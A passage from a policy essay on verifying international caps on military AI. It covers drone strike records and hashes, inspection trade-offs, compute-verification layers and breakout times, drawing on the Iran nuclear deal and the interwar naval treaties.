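State A keeps the recordings. An international inspectorate collects only the hashes, which would be useless to State B even if they leaked. Perhaps a year later, when the recordings no longer have much military value, the inspectorate asks State A for the recordings of some attacks, chosen at random or because of a complaint, and recalculates their hashes. If the hashes match, nobody has altered the files. The times should show that the order came before the launch, and the station's code on the drone should show that the station and drone were in contact.

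Inspectors could handle a large number of attacks by checking a random sample. By the same arithmetic as for the CFE inspections, a sample of 300 recordings would very probably include at least one violation if 1% of attacks were violations, whether the army had made 10,000 attacks or 5 million. Altmann expects the cost to be negligible compared with that of the weapons, since armed forces already record their remote attacks. That is plausible for a large drone but less so for one that costs a few hundred dollars.

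Cheap drones cause another difficulty, because most of them blow up on impact and destroy the glass box on board. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station just before the strike, so that the station can calculate both hashes. The inspectorate would then have no independent evidence from the weapon. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for these drones, which Russia and Ukraine use by the thousand every day, still need work.

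### Jamming

A drone that has lost its link cannot receive an order, and Gubrud and Altmann would require its commander to hold fire. This would be a serious disadvantage in a war with heavy jamming. If jamming stopped 70 of every 100 piloted drones but no autonomous ones, a state limited to piloted drones would need more than three of them to do the work of one autonomous drone.

State A could ask for approval earlier in the flight. Its operator might approve a truck as the target from two kilometres away and let the software follow it after the link failed. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone would take 72 seconds to arrive, during which the truck could disappear behind trees and a different one could drive out. The software would then decide which truck to hit, though the recording would show a genuine approval.

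The treaty could allow no more than ten seconds between the loss of the link and the strike, in which time the drone would travel about 280 metres at that speed. Any jammer with a longer reach would then protect the truck. Radio jamming does not affect drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which both sides use in Ukraine. The cable could also carry the drone's data until impact, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

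Jamming would also destroy evidence, since a jammed drone cannot send its last data home. If the inspectorate treated every incomplete record as a violation, State B could put State A in breach by jamming its drones. But if the inspectorate accepted jamming as an excuse, State A could use it for any autonomous attack. This would be less of a problem for large reusable drones, which bring their glass boxes back with them.

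### Forged records

A matching hash doesn't prove the recording was genuine. State A could have a computer issue the approvals with the officers' electronic keys, and fake the video of their hands. The video would have to match the events on the screen and be ready within seconds, because the glass box stamps the time. This would have been very difficult in 2013, but AI can now generate convincing video. Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

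It would be easier to employ real people who approve everything. Suppose 2,000 drones attack within ten minutes and 20 operators approve the strikes. Each operator has six seconds per target, which is hardly enough time to look at it before approving. Altmann suggests watching for signs like this, including reactions too fast for a person and swarms that split into more groups than the operators could control. A treaty could go further and require at least 30 seconds per approval. The same attack would then need 100 operators, and inspectors could check the times in the records.

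State A could also leave some drones off the register and record nothing. If State B found the wreckage of one, a drone without a registered glass box would itself be a violation, just as an untagged tank would be. State A would probably claim that State B had removed the box.

Gubrud and Altmann argue in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* that inspections and national intelligence should reveal any violation large enough to matter strategically. They expect powerful autonomous weapons to need extensive testing, which is hard to hide. But their own example of the software switch weakens this argument. A state could openly test a legal drone that finds, identifies and follows targets by itself but needs human approval to attack. It would then only need to test attacks without that approval in secret.

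The scheme is therefore better suited to investigating suspected war crimes than to preventing a surprise attack. Commanders may be more careful if they expect inspectors to read the records, but a government that expects to win the war within a month has less reason to care what inspectors will find a year later.

### Humanitarian rules and military advantage

The ICRC's proposed rules are meant to protect people in war, but State A and State B also want protection against losing a war, and these aims can conflict. The ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack tanks, radars, missiles and warships because it considers attacks on these targets the least dangerous to civilians. But State A most fears an attack that disables its radar in the first minutes of a war. State B could build 10,000 drones that attacked only radars and missile launchers, each operating in a small area for half an hour,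 and still follow all the ICRC's proposed rules.

A ban on unpredictable weapons would constrain State B little, because its generals don't want drones that hit the wrong things. A ban on targeting people would constrain it more, especially in a war like the one in Ukraine, where small drones constantly attack infantry. Under that ban, State B could still use autonomous weapons against the targets it values most.

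Human approval of every strike would limit military advantage much more directly. Altmann thinks the strongest military motive for autonomy is probably speed, since a machine can react in a fraction of a second while a person may need minutes. Approval would remove much of that advantage, and it would give two nervous armies time to think before returning fire. Gubrud and Altmann would exempt some defences against incoming missiles and shells, where a person is too slow to help. But armies would find approval the hardest limit to accept because it would slow them down, and Turkey's statement shows how carefully a drone-making state avoids committing to it.

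States sometimes keep humanitarian rules without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. A government could give up either weapon without worrying much about cheating because neither was likely to decide a war, whereas autonomous drones might. Gubrud and Altmann accept this distinction. They consider their scheme sufficient for weapons aimed at people and ordinary military targets, but say that weapons of strategic concern may need stronger measures.

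A cap designed to prevent surprise attacks would have to protect some targets that the ICRC would let autonomous weapons attack, such as early-warning radars and the launchers of nuclear missiles. A treaty could combine the two approaches by forbidding autonomous attacks on people and on these strategic targets, while allowing them on tanks and artillery. State B would then keep a list of permitted targets in each drone's software and could add radars to it on the day the war began.

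## Would rivals open their military AI to inspection?

State A could keep its drone software secret and ask State B to trust it, or it could admit inspectors who might learn how to defeat the drones. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this dilemma has prevented many arms treaties. They point out that fear of cheating can't be the whole explanation, because a state can always prove its honesty by admitting inspectors. But inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see things that would help their own side in a war.

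### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman turn this argument into a model of bargaining between a state that may arm and a state that watches it. Suppose State A is watching State B's cyber unit. Each round has four steps:

1. State A offers State B a share of whatever they are disputing, or takes a costly step such as attacking, imposing sanctions or arming itself.
2. State B decides whether to admit inspectors, and accepts or rejects the offer.
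3. If State B accepts, it decides whether to arm in secret, which costs money and may fail.
4. State A may detect the attempt, and is more likely to if State B has admitted inspectors.

Without a deal, State B arms, because a stronger state can demand more. State A may respond by arming too or by attacking. Both would gain if State B held back in return for better offers, but State B will keep such a deal only if cheating doesn't pay. If future rounds matter as much as the present one, the condition is:

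[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given round, and τ is the chance that State A detects a programme that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit State B loses if the deal ends, G is the value of success to State B, and k is the cost of the programme. Success also ends the deal, because State B's new strength becomes obvious.

Suppose S is 10, G is 60, k is 1 and λ is 10%. State B expects to gain 5 by cheating (0.1 × 60 − 1), so State A needs at least a 44% chance of detecting a programme in progress. If λ rises to 15%, State A needs at least a 76% chance. Programmes that succeed quickly therefore require closer monitoring. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than equally powerful cyber-weapons, because warships are large and look different from civilian ships.

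Closer monitoring also improves State A's prospects in a war. Beyond some point, State A would rather use what it has learned to attack than keep the deal. State B expects this and refuses to open up that far. If State B will accept inspections that give at most a 60% chance of detecting cheating, a deal is possible when State A needs a 44% chance but not when it needs 76%. If inspections revealed nothing useful in war, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat.

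### Iraq, Britain and the INF Treaty

Coe and Vaynman's main case is Iraq before the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. They attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of a coup, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz. The United States was secretly helping Saddam's opponents, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with plotters.

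Inspectors had good reason to search the presidential palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. Inspectors also needed to question the Special Security Office, which was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites like these. In captured recordings, officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

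The recordings and the pattern of obstruction are good evidence of Saddam's motives. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the war would not have happened without the trade-off. That is harder to accept, since it assumes that Washington wanted to remove Saddam only because of the weapons.

A state may also want to hide its weaknesses. Between the world wars, the British Admiralty warned that inspections might reveal dangerously low stocks of war material. State A might similarly refuse inspections because its drones often fail. The naval treaties of the period avoided this problem because spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction without the builder's permission.

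The negotiators of the INF Treaty eased the trade-off. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but later decided it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own most sensitive factories. Its next proposal limited inspectors to one production facility. A sensor there would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

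Soviet leaders also became less worried about inspections, because they concluded that their generals were mostly hiding waste and incompetence. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by political change at home can lead rivals to accept arms control, sometimes with intensive verification. State B's refusal this year might therefore not be permanent.

### Which technologies can states inspect safely?

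*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. It classifies weapons by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the two versions look like, how states develop and deploy them, and how quickly a civilian version can become a military one. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors of a widely used technology are more likely to learn secrets unrelated to the treaty.

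| | Military use easy to distinguish | Military use hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for a treaty | Nuclear technology: treaties with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Tanks and bombers: treaties with limited inspections or none | Cyber tools and probably targeting software: almost no treaties |

Long-range missiles were once hard to distinguish from space rockets. Talks on a missile freeze failed in 1964, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos and looked different from space rockets, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

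Inspectors have to go inside a nuclear plant because the same equipment can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. But nuclear plants are usually isolated from other military activity, so inspectors learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

Tanks are easy to recognise and have few civilian counterparts. But armies keep them alongside many other things, so the CFE Treaty limited where inspectors could go and how long they could stay. Vaynman and Volpe include bombers in the broader category of fixed-wing aircraft. Outsiders can tell military aircraft from civilian ones, but inspectors at an air base or aircraft factory may see much more than bombers. SALT II avoided this problem by relying on satellites.

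Cyber tools are in what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". A program that tests a bank's defences can also attack a bank, so inspectors need to look closely. But computers are part of almost everything a modern state does, so close inspection could reveal many other secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe left targeting software out of their data because it is a component, not a complete weapon. But they expect military AI in general to fall into the dead zone, and targeting software fits that description well. Nearly the same image-recognition software can guide a delivery robot or a missile, and an inspector who understood the version in State A's drones might also learn how to deceive State A's other weapons.

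Vaynman and Volpe judge that 23 of their 29 cases strongly support the theory and that none contradicts it. The treaty banning chemical weapons is a hopeful example because it has intrusive inspections even though industry uses chemicals everywhere. Armed forces kept chemical weapons in specialised units, so inspectors learned little about the rest of the army. AI is a harder case because it is spreading through armed forces as well as industry.

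A more serious limitation for military caps is that the theory is about whether outsiders can tell military technology from civilian technology, while a cap often requires them to tell two military versions apart. A tank that chooses its own targets, for example, can look exactly like one that doesn't. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) describes weapons in which AI takes over only if the link to the operator fails. In an exercise without jamming, a drone of this kind might behave just like a piloted one.

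### Six layers of verification

Engineers are looking for an equivalent of the INF sensor that would give inspectors one fact about an AI system and nothing else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification for AI that uses thousands of advanced chips over several months. Each layer is meant to detect violations on its own, so a state would have to evade all six.

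| Layer | What it observes | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Code and data that the chip processes | Some exist, but attackers can probably defeat them |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Mostly designs; the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signals | Technical problems remain |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that staff report | Could start soon |
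| Interviews | Violations that staff reveal under questioning | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Intercepted messages, stolen files and spies' reports | Already in use |

Inspectors would learn the most from security features in the chips. Secure boot restricts a chip to approved system software, and that software could make the chip sign a record of the code and data behind each model. Nvidia and other companies already sell chips with related features, but such hardware has a mixed security record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke one of Intel's security modules. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s with safer chips could cost $120 billion.

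Network taps could work with existing chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a data centre's traffic in a way both sides could trust. The design is still schematic and does not address hidden chips.

Inspectors would use analog sensors to estimate how much computation a data centre had done, then compare the total with what the state declared. They would also rerun random parts of the declared training on their own computers to check that it gave the same result. If the declared work explained only 80% of the power used, the chips were probably doing something else as well.

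The other three layers rely mainly on how hard it is to keep a large group of people quiet. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible ways to check limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready to use, and Scher warns that others may prove undesirable.

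### Confirming a fact without revealing the model

Suppose State B wants to know whether State A's targeting model ever selects a person as a target. The two states could test it on what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both have secured. State B would supply the chips, so that it could trust the result. State A would control the room and its cables, so that nothing could leave except the answer. A test might go as follows:

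1. The two states agree on a program that can report only "pass" or "fail".
2. State A loads its model, and the computer calculates the model's hash.
3. State B loads test images that State A has not seen.
4. The computer reports the hash and the result, and the states erase everything else.

A pass-or-fail answer reveals one bit of information, so even 1,000 tests would reveal only a tiny part of a 100-megabyte model, which contains 800 million bits. But a single bit can be valuable. If State B included pictures of soldiers in new camouflage among the test images, a "pass" could mean that the camouflage worked. State A might therefore want a neutral organisation to choose the images, although Iraq's experience shows that a rival can infiltrate such an organisation.

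An AI auditor could examine the model more flexibly than a fixed test could, and the states could erase the auditor's memory afterwards. They could also use Confidential Computing, a hardware feature that lets a chip run an agreed program on encrypted data from several parties without revealing any party's data to the others. The AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. However, current versions probably have flaws that a determined state could exploit.

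A zero-knowledge proof would rely on mathematics instead of a trusted computer. In the usual illustration, a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. He hides them behind his back, decides whether to swap them, and shows them again. A woman with normal sight can always tell whether he swapped them, while someone bluffing would be right only half the time. A bluffer would have less than a one in a million chance of giving 20 correct answers in a row, so after 20 rounds he can be confident that she sees a difference, but he still doesn't know which ball is red.

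For an AI model, State A would first give State B the hash of the weights. It would then run the agreed test and produce a proof that the model with that hash had given the reported result. State B could check the proof without seeing the weights, and a false result would almost certainly fail the check. Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model, so the method is more practical for a small targeting model than for a large hacking model.

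Inspectors would still have to check hashes on the drones, and neither method would reveal a second model. Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part. If State B had a 95% chance of detecting a faked test but only a 10% chance of finding a hidden model, State A would submit a compliant model for testing and hide another.

### Small, secret models on weapons

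The six layers are designed for large-scale computing. Baker and colleagues list limits on military models among the rules that the layers could help verify, but they warn that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military uses. Two thousand H100s running at full speed for 90 days could perform about 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is almost 130,000 times what State A needs to train its targeting model. Koopmanschap and Barten's study of verification also excludes consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, although a small model can run on either.

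Analog sensors would almost certainly miss the training. If State A used one of a data centre's 10,000 chips, the centre's power use would change by about 0.01%. Network taps would not help either, because a model that fits on one chip doesn't need to send data to other chips.

Security features in chips could in principle record even a small model. But every drone would need an approved processor, and State A would worry that State B had hidden an off switch in the processors. State A could also put ordinary processors in undeclared drones.

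Whistleblowers and interviews are more likely to expose a violation when more people know about it. If each person has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, a team of ten has about a 10% chance of exposure that year, while a group of 500 has more than a 99% chance. But a few programmers could write the forbidden software, and the technicians who installed it might think it was a routine update.

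National intelligence is probably the most useful layer of verification, because State B doesn't need State A's permission to recruit a programmer or steal a file. Once a war has started, State B can also examine wreckage, as Ukraine has done with Russian drones. But showing the evidence to other governments might expose the spy who supplied it, so State B could be sure of a violation and still be unable to prove it publicly.

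The layers would work better against State B's cyber unit if the unit ran thousands of copies of a large model. That would take a big data centre, which network taps, analog sensors and secure chips could monitor once engineers have made those devices reliable. State B would still have to let its rival help design devices for the building where it keeps its lists of targets and the software flaws it has found but not reported.

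## How quickly could a state exceed a cap once it decided to?

Even if inspectors confirmed that State A was complying with every cap, State B would want to know how quickly State A could exceed one if it changed its mind. Breakout time is the time a state needs to go from compliance to a prohibited capability. It should be longer than the time the other side needs to detect the breach and respond. If State A needs 25 days to break out, and State B needs 30 days to detect the breach and another 25 to respond, State A has the prohibited capability for 30 days before State B's response is ready.

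Most practical experience with this test comes from Iran's nuclear programme. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former senior official of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), estimated how long it would take to detect a breach. If Iran made no effort to hide it, IAEA inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the agency's board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran hid its work, inspectors might depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse, and follow-up samples would take at least another month. Heinonen thought this would leave other governments only three or four months to act.

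### The one-year figure for Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed with six world powers to limit its nuclear programme. The American government wanted Iran to need at least a year to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Ernest Moniz, then the US energy secretary, has said that before the negotiations Iran needed only a couple of months.

Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). According to Heinonen, Iran would need about 5,000 SWU to enrich enough natural uranium for one bomb. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges. If each produced 0.9 SWU a year, all of them together would produce 4,554 SWU a year and take about 13 months to enrich enough for a bomb (5,000 ÷ 4,554 ≈ 1.1 years).

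The 0.9 figure is a middle value. Heinonen put the centrifuges' average output at 0.75 to 1 SWU a year, and Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* argued for the upper end. The Wisconsin Project's *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement* used 0.79 but assumed a smaller bomb that would need only 4,000 SWU.

| Work for one bomb (SWU) | Output per centrifuge (SWU a year) | Breakout time with 5,060 centrifuges |
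|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.75 | 15.8 months |
| 5,000 | 0.9 | 13.2 months |
| 5,000 | 1 | 11.9 months |
| 4,000 | 0.79 | 12.0 months |

The starting material matters more than any of these assumptions. The Wisconsin Project estimated that, with enough low-enriched uranium, the same centrifuges could finish in 2.9 months. FPRI's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes two physicists who described low-enriched uranium as "stored enrichment work". The deal therefore also capped Iran's stock at 300 kilograms, well below the 1,053 kilograms that the Wisconsin Project thought a bomb would need.

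Albright (2015), in *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, testimony to the US Senate, broadly confirmed the one-year figure, with an average estimate of 12 to 14 months. But Iran also had about 1,200 faster centrifuges that the deal only required it to store. If it reinstalled them at a plausible rate, breakout would take six or seven months. Brookings replied to a similar argument about the stored first-generation machines that Iran had never installed more than about 6,000 in a year, that centrifuges break if technicians rush the work, and that inspectors would notice. This is a good answer for thousands of old machines, but a weaker one for 1,200 new ones that each do several times as much work.

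The margin was also temporary. Albright expected breakout time to fall to about six months by the deal's thirteenth year and, after the fifteenth year, possibly to a few days, as the limits expired and Iran installed better centrifuges.

### What the figure left out

Once it had enriched enough uranium for a bomb, Iran would still have had to turn the gas into metal, build the explosive device and fit it to a missile. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) cites a leaked Israeli assessment from that year that Iran would need six months to make the material but about two years to build the weapon. Few governments would risk being attacked for the sake of one untested bomb, and preparing several would take longer. Breakout time also measures what a state is able to do, so it is little help in judging whether the state wants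 a bomb.

The calculation assumes that a state acts openly and as fast as it can at known sites. Heinonen also described a "sneak-out", which happens at secret sites, and a "creep-out", in which a state exceeds a limit gradually. An interim deal capped Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium gas in 2013, and Heinonen complained that inspectors had never since reported a total below the cap. Brookings replied that Iran had brought the stock down by each deadline. The 2015 deal left room for similar disputes, because Iran could produce about 100 kilograms a month but hold no more than 300, so it would have to keep getting rid of the excess.

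Secret sites were harder to deal with. Iran could delay access to a suspect site for up to 24 days. Albright thought Iran could clear out a small centrifuge plant in that time, but not one with thousands of machines. State B, by contrast, would need only about a minute to delete a hacking model.

### What happened to the deal

The United States left the deal in May 2018. From July 2019, the IAEA found that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and 2025 UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). By June 2020, estimates of Iran's breakout time had fallen to three to six months. Iran had announced each step in advance, and the Arms Control Association judged that it was pressing for sanctions relief rather than rushing to build a bomb.

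Iran stopped the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and United Nations sanctions returned that September. The Congressional Research Service considers the deal effectively dead.

The one-year margin worked while the main parties kept to the deal, since nobody caught Iran racing for a bomb, but it could not keep them in the deal. The bombing also made later breaches harder to detect. In November 2026, Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites. They could not verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which they should normally check every month, and did not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. If State B plans to answer a breach by bombing State A's data centres, it should expect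 to know less about State A's programme afterwards.

### The stages of an AI breakout

To break out of a cap on military AI, a state may have to gather chips, train or fine-tune a model, test it, install it, and train the forces that will use it. The breakout time is the total time these stages take, less any overlap.

The second stage is the easiest to calculate. Chips rarely reach full speed in training. At about 40% of its maximum, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, so a thousand of them would finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

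| Chips | Time for 10^22 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

A cluster of 16 chips, the largest that the MIRI agreement leaves unmonitored, would need five years to reach the agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP, and more efficient training methods would probably make the run obsolete before it finished. But if a military cap were 10^22 FLOP, the same cluster could reach it in 18 days.

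A finished general model is much like low-enriched uranium, because somebody has already done most of the work. With 16 chips, State B could fine-tune a downloaded model on exploits in under three hours. State B's cyber unit already has computers and trained staff, so it could exceed a cap on hacking ability within days. Getting into State A's most important networks might still take months.

### A drone fleet and a sonar network

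Installation and military training times vary far more than computing time. Suppose State A has 100,000 remotely piloted drones with processors fast enough for autonomous targeting. State B wants a network of 200 groups of underwater microphones to track the submarines that carry State A's nuclear missiles. The model training times below come from the earlier estimates for a targeting model and a sonar classifier, and the times for testing and military training are guesses.

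| Stage | State A's drone fleet | State B's sonar network |
|---|---|---|
| Gather chips | No time; one is enough | No time; one is enough |
| Train the model | 3.5 days | 14 hours |
| Test it | 2 weeks | 6 months |
| Install it | 17 hours, with 1,000 technicians | 50 months, with two ships each laying two groups a month |
| Train the forces | 1 week | 3 months |
| Total | About 25 days | About 5 years |

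State A could shorten its 25 days by training and testing the software in secret. It would then only need to install the update, and could have most of its fleet ready within a day. Secret preparation would help State B much less, because it has to lay its microphones at sea, and State A would probably notice the ships long before the network was complete. A cap on the number of sensors would therefore give State A years of warning, while a cap on the sonar software alone would give it almost none if the sensors were already in place.

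The time real programmes take also varies widely. The US Navy took several years to build SOSUS, its first large network of seabed microphones, in the 1950s. Its later submarine sonar programme has aimed to issue new software and new processors, each about every two years, while mostly keeping the existing sensors. Software can also take a long time. From July 2023, the Pentagon refused for about a year to accept F-35 fighters with new onboard computers because testing was behind schedule.

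A small drone is much simpler than a fighter, and a failed update doesn't kill a pilot, so an army can accept more mistakes. Ukraine's 50,000 guided drones were expected to take months to deliver, but that time was for supplying hardware, not updating software. A state in a hurry could also skip steps that the US Navy or Air Force would consider essential. State B should therefore plan for something faster than an ordinary peacetime programme.

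### How much time is enough?

The test covers both detecting a violation and responding to it, and researchers have said less about the response. Koopmanschap and Barten, for example, end their analysis of AI agreements at detection. They also warn that their figure for detectable data centres, 10,000 H100-equivalents, rests on a single analysis. That analysis shows that detection is possible at that scale, but not how small a site could be and still be found.

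*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in general AI in which one country leads and another is six months behind. If the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress had come from learning from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. The leader's response window is those 12 months minus the time it needs to restart its own programme.

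The longer a pause lasts, the less time a follower would need to catch up by cheating, even if both countries had kept the agreement until then. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months during the pause. On that assumption, a follower that starts cheating after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would catch up in 5.7 months.

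Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both countries keep the pause, 3.2 if it cheats and its rival doesn't respond, and 1.0 in an open race. If the rival detects the cheating in time, the two end up in an open race. A 32% chance of timely detection is enough to remove the gain from cheating, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

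More than two-thirds of attempts would still succeed. If the window halves, inspectors have to work twice as fast to keep the same 32% chance. At Gan's assumed costs, monitoring is no longer worthwhile after about 19 months, or about 11 months if the leader needs two months to restart.

Gan chose these payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates aren't forecasts, but the mechanism would apply to military caps. State A could stay below a cap on autonomous aircraft while adding chips and buying faster drone processors every year, which would shorten the time it needs to break out. By Gan's formula, a 25-day breakout window would need almost 15 times as much monitoring as a 12-month one. Negotiators would have to lower the hardware limits regularly or accept that the cap protects them less each year.

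Gan also finds that evenly matched countries have less time, because a secret advance immediately puts the cheat ahead. An agreement between them can therefore work only if a small lead is not decisive. This is a serious problem for drones, because a few weeks with 100,000 autonomous aircraft might be enough to win a battle. It is less serious for a sonar network that a state has only partly built.

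### Chips that stay in place

The MIRI researchers concede that breakout time under their draft agreement may be too short. The draft keeps existing AI chips in monitored data centres so that people can still use current models. A government that expelled the inspectors could use those chips for forbidden training, and 10,000 of them could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days. Superintelligence would presumably take far more computation, and possibly new methods. If states instead scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, the researchers think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the more permissive version to preserve safe uses of AI, and hope that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the agreement will be enough.

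Scrapping data-centre chips would do little to enforce caps on narrow systems. A world with 99.9% fewer AI chips would still have plenty for training drone software. Scrapping them would do more to limit State B's cyber unit, which needs far more chips.

The 12-month notice for leaving the MIRI agreement helps only against a state that gives notice. MIRI's summary says that the coalition could use those months to make sure the departing state does not keep the capacity to build superintelligence, and the state would have to cooperate. A state planning a surprise would stay in the agreement and cheat. The draft also gives a state five days to answer an inquiry, and a three-day training run could finish within that time.

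A notice period for military caps could also help the state that is leaving. Finke points out that if developers expect an agreement to expire, they can use the remaining time to prepare for faster work afterwards. State A could spend its 12 months buying processors, training technicians and writing software, all legally, and convert its drones on the first day after the treaty ended. Negotiators could reduce this risk by requiring a freeze on purchases and more inspections as soon as a state gave notice.

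### Ways to lengthen breakout

Hardware limits would add the most time for drones. If refitting the processor took eight hours per drone, State A would need 100 working days for installation instead of 17 hours. It would also need 100,000 processors. The treaty could let State A keep them in sealed storage, as Iran kept its centrifuges, or require it to destroy them.

Brookings opposed destroying Iran's old centrifuges because Iran would have demanded a factory to replace machines that wore out, and a legal factory could have hidden secret production. This argument against destruction is weaker for drone processors, because they have civilian uses and factories will make them anyway. State A could buy new ones, but an order for 100,000 might attract attention.

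*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses limiting the speed of connections between small groups of chips in a data centre, so that the groups could not easily train one large model together. A state would have to rewire the data centre before it could use all the chips there for a forbidden training run. Engineers might get round the limit by compressing the data the groups exchange. A state that openly defied the agreement for years could also make its own chips.

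Another proposal is to build the rules into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure devices, called flexHEGs, that would check or enforce agreed limits on AI chips. The paper suggests that they could also confirm which restrictions a military drone's software contains. But it says that preventing an army from swapping out the devices during a conflict is "a very difficult problem".

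Such locks can also slow a rival's response. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers a state that has secretly learned to defeat the locks on its chips. When it breaks out, its rival may still be working out how to unlock its own chips, which lengthens the first state's lead. A lock would help most if a short violation could be decisive. If detection were nearly instant, such a violation would have to give the state an advantage it could use within hours, such as in a massive cyber-attack.

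A limit on testing would force a state to use weapons it had not fully tried. In *Appendix D*, the Arms Control Association argued that Iran would have had this problem with a nuclear bomb, because other countries would very likely detect a test explosion. The association also noted that a country with one untested weapon would be relying on it to work perfectly. A drone army does not have this problem, because it can lose 2,000 of its 10,000 aircraft to faulty software and still win. Drone tests are also much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion. Testing limits would work better for the sonar network, because State B would have to try it against real submarines.

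A limit on exercises would be easier to verify. The treaty might forbid exercises in which more than 50 armed drones fly without individual pilots, and satellites or invited observers could watch for violations. State A's officers would then have little practice launching thousands of autonomous drones without hitting their own troops, which might add weeks or months to a careful army's breakout. But State A could rehearse nearly everything with legal drones that wait for a person's approval, and an army already at war could practise every day.

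State B could also respond faster. If it kept its own autonomous software ready and needed only a day to install it, State A's 30-day advantage would fall to six days. Both armies could then break the cap overnight, and in a crisis each would have a strong reason to do so first.

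## Can the decisive military uses be listed in advance?

A treaty that names cyber-attack and autonomous aircraft does nothing about a use of AI that its authors did not think of or could not agree on. The difficulty of naming in advance every military use of AI that could prove decisive is the coverage problem. It rests on an argument in three steps:

1. A cap binds only the domains on the treaty's list.
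2. States move money and talent from the listed domains to the unlisted ones.
3. An unlisted domain may turn out to decide a war, and nobody can know which one on the day of signing.

If all three steps are true, State A could see State B comply with every cap and still fear defeat. The first step is true of any list. The second is plausible but hard to prove, because a state might have invested in the unlisted domain anyway. The third is the weakest, because it requires a single use of AI to be both powerful enough to decide a war and a surprise. In two famous arms treaties, governments knew what they were leaving out.

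### Cruisers after the Washington treaty

The Washington Naval Treaty of February 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. It also capped total aircraft carrier tonnage at 135,000 each for the United States and Britain, according to *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States. The treaty did not limit the number of other warships, but none could exceed 10,000 tons or carry guns larger than eight inches.

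The negotiators did consider cruisers. Fanning (1994) explains in *Peace and Disarmament* that France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers it would need to fight them. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, settled for a limit on size.

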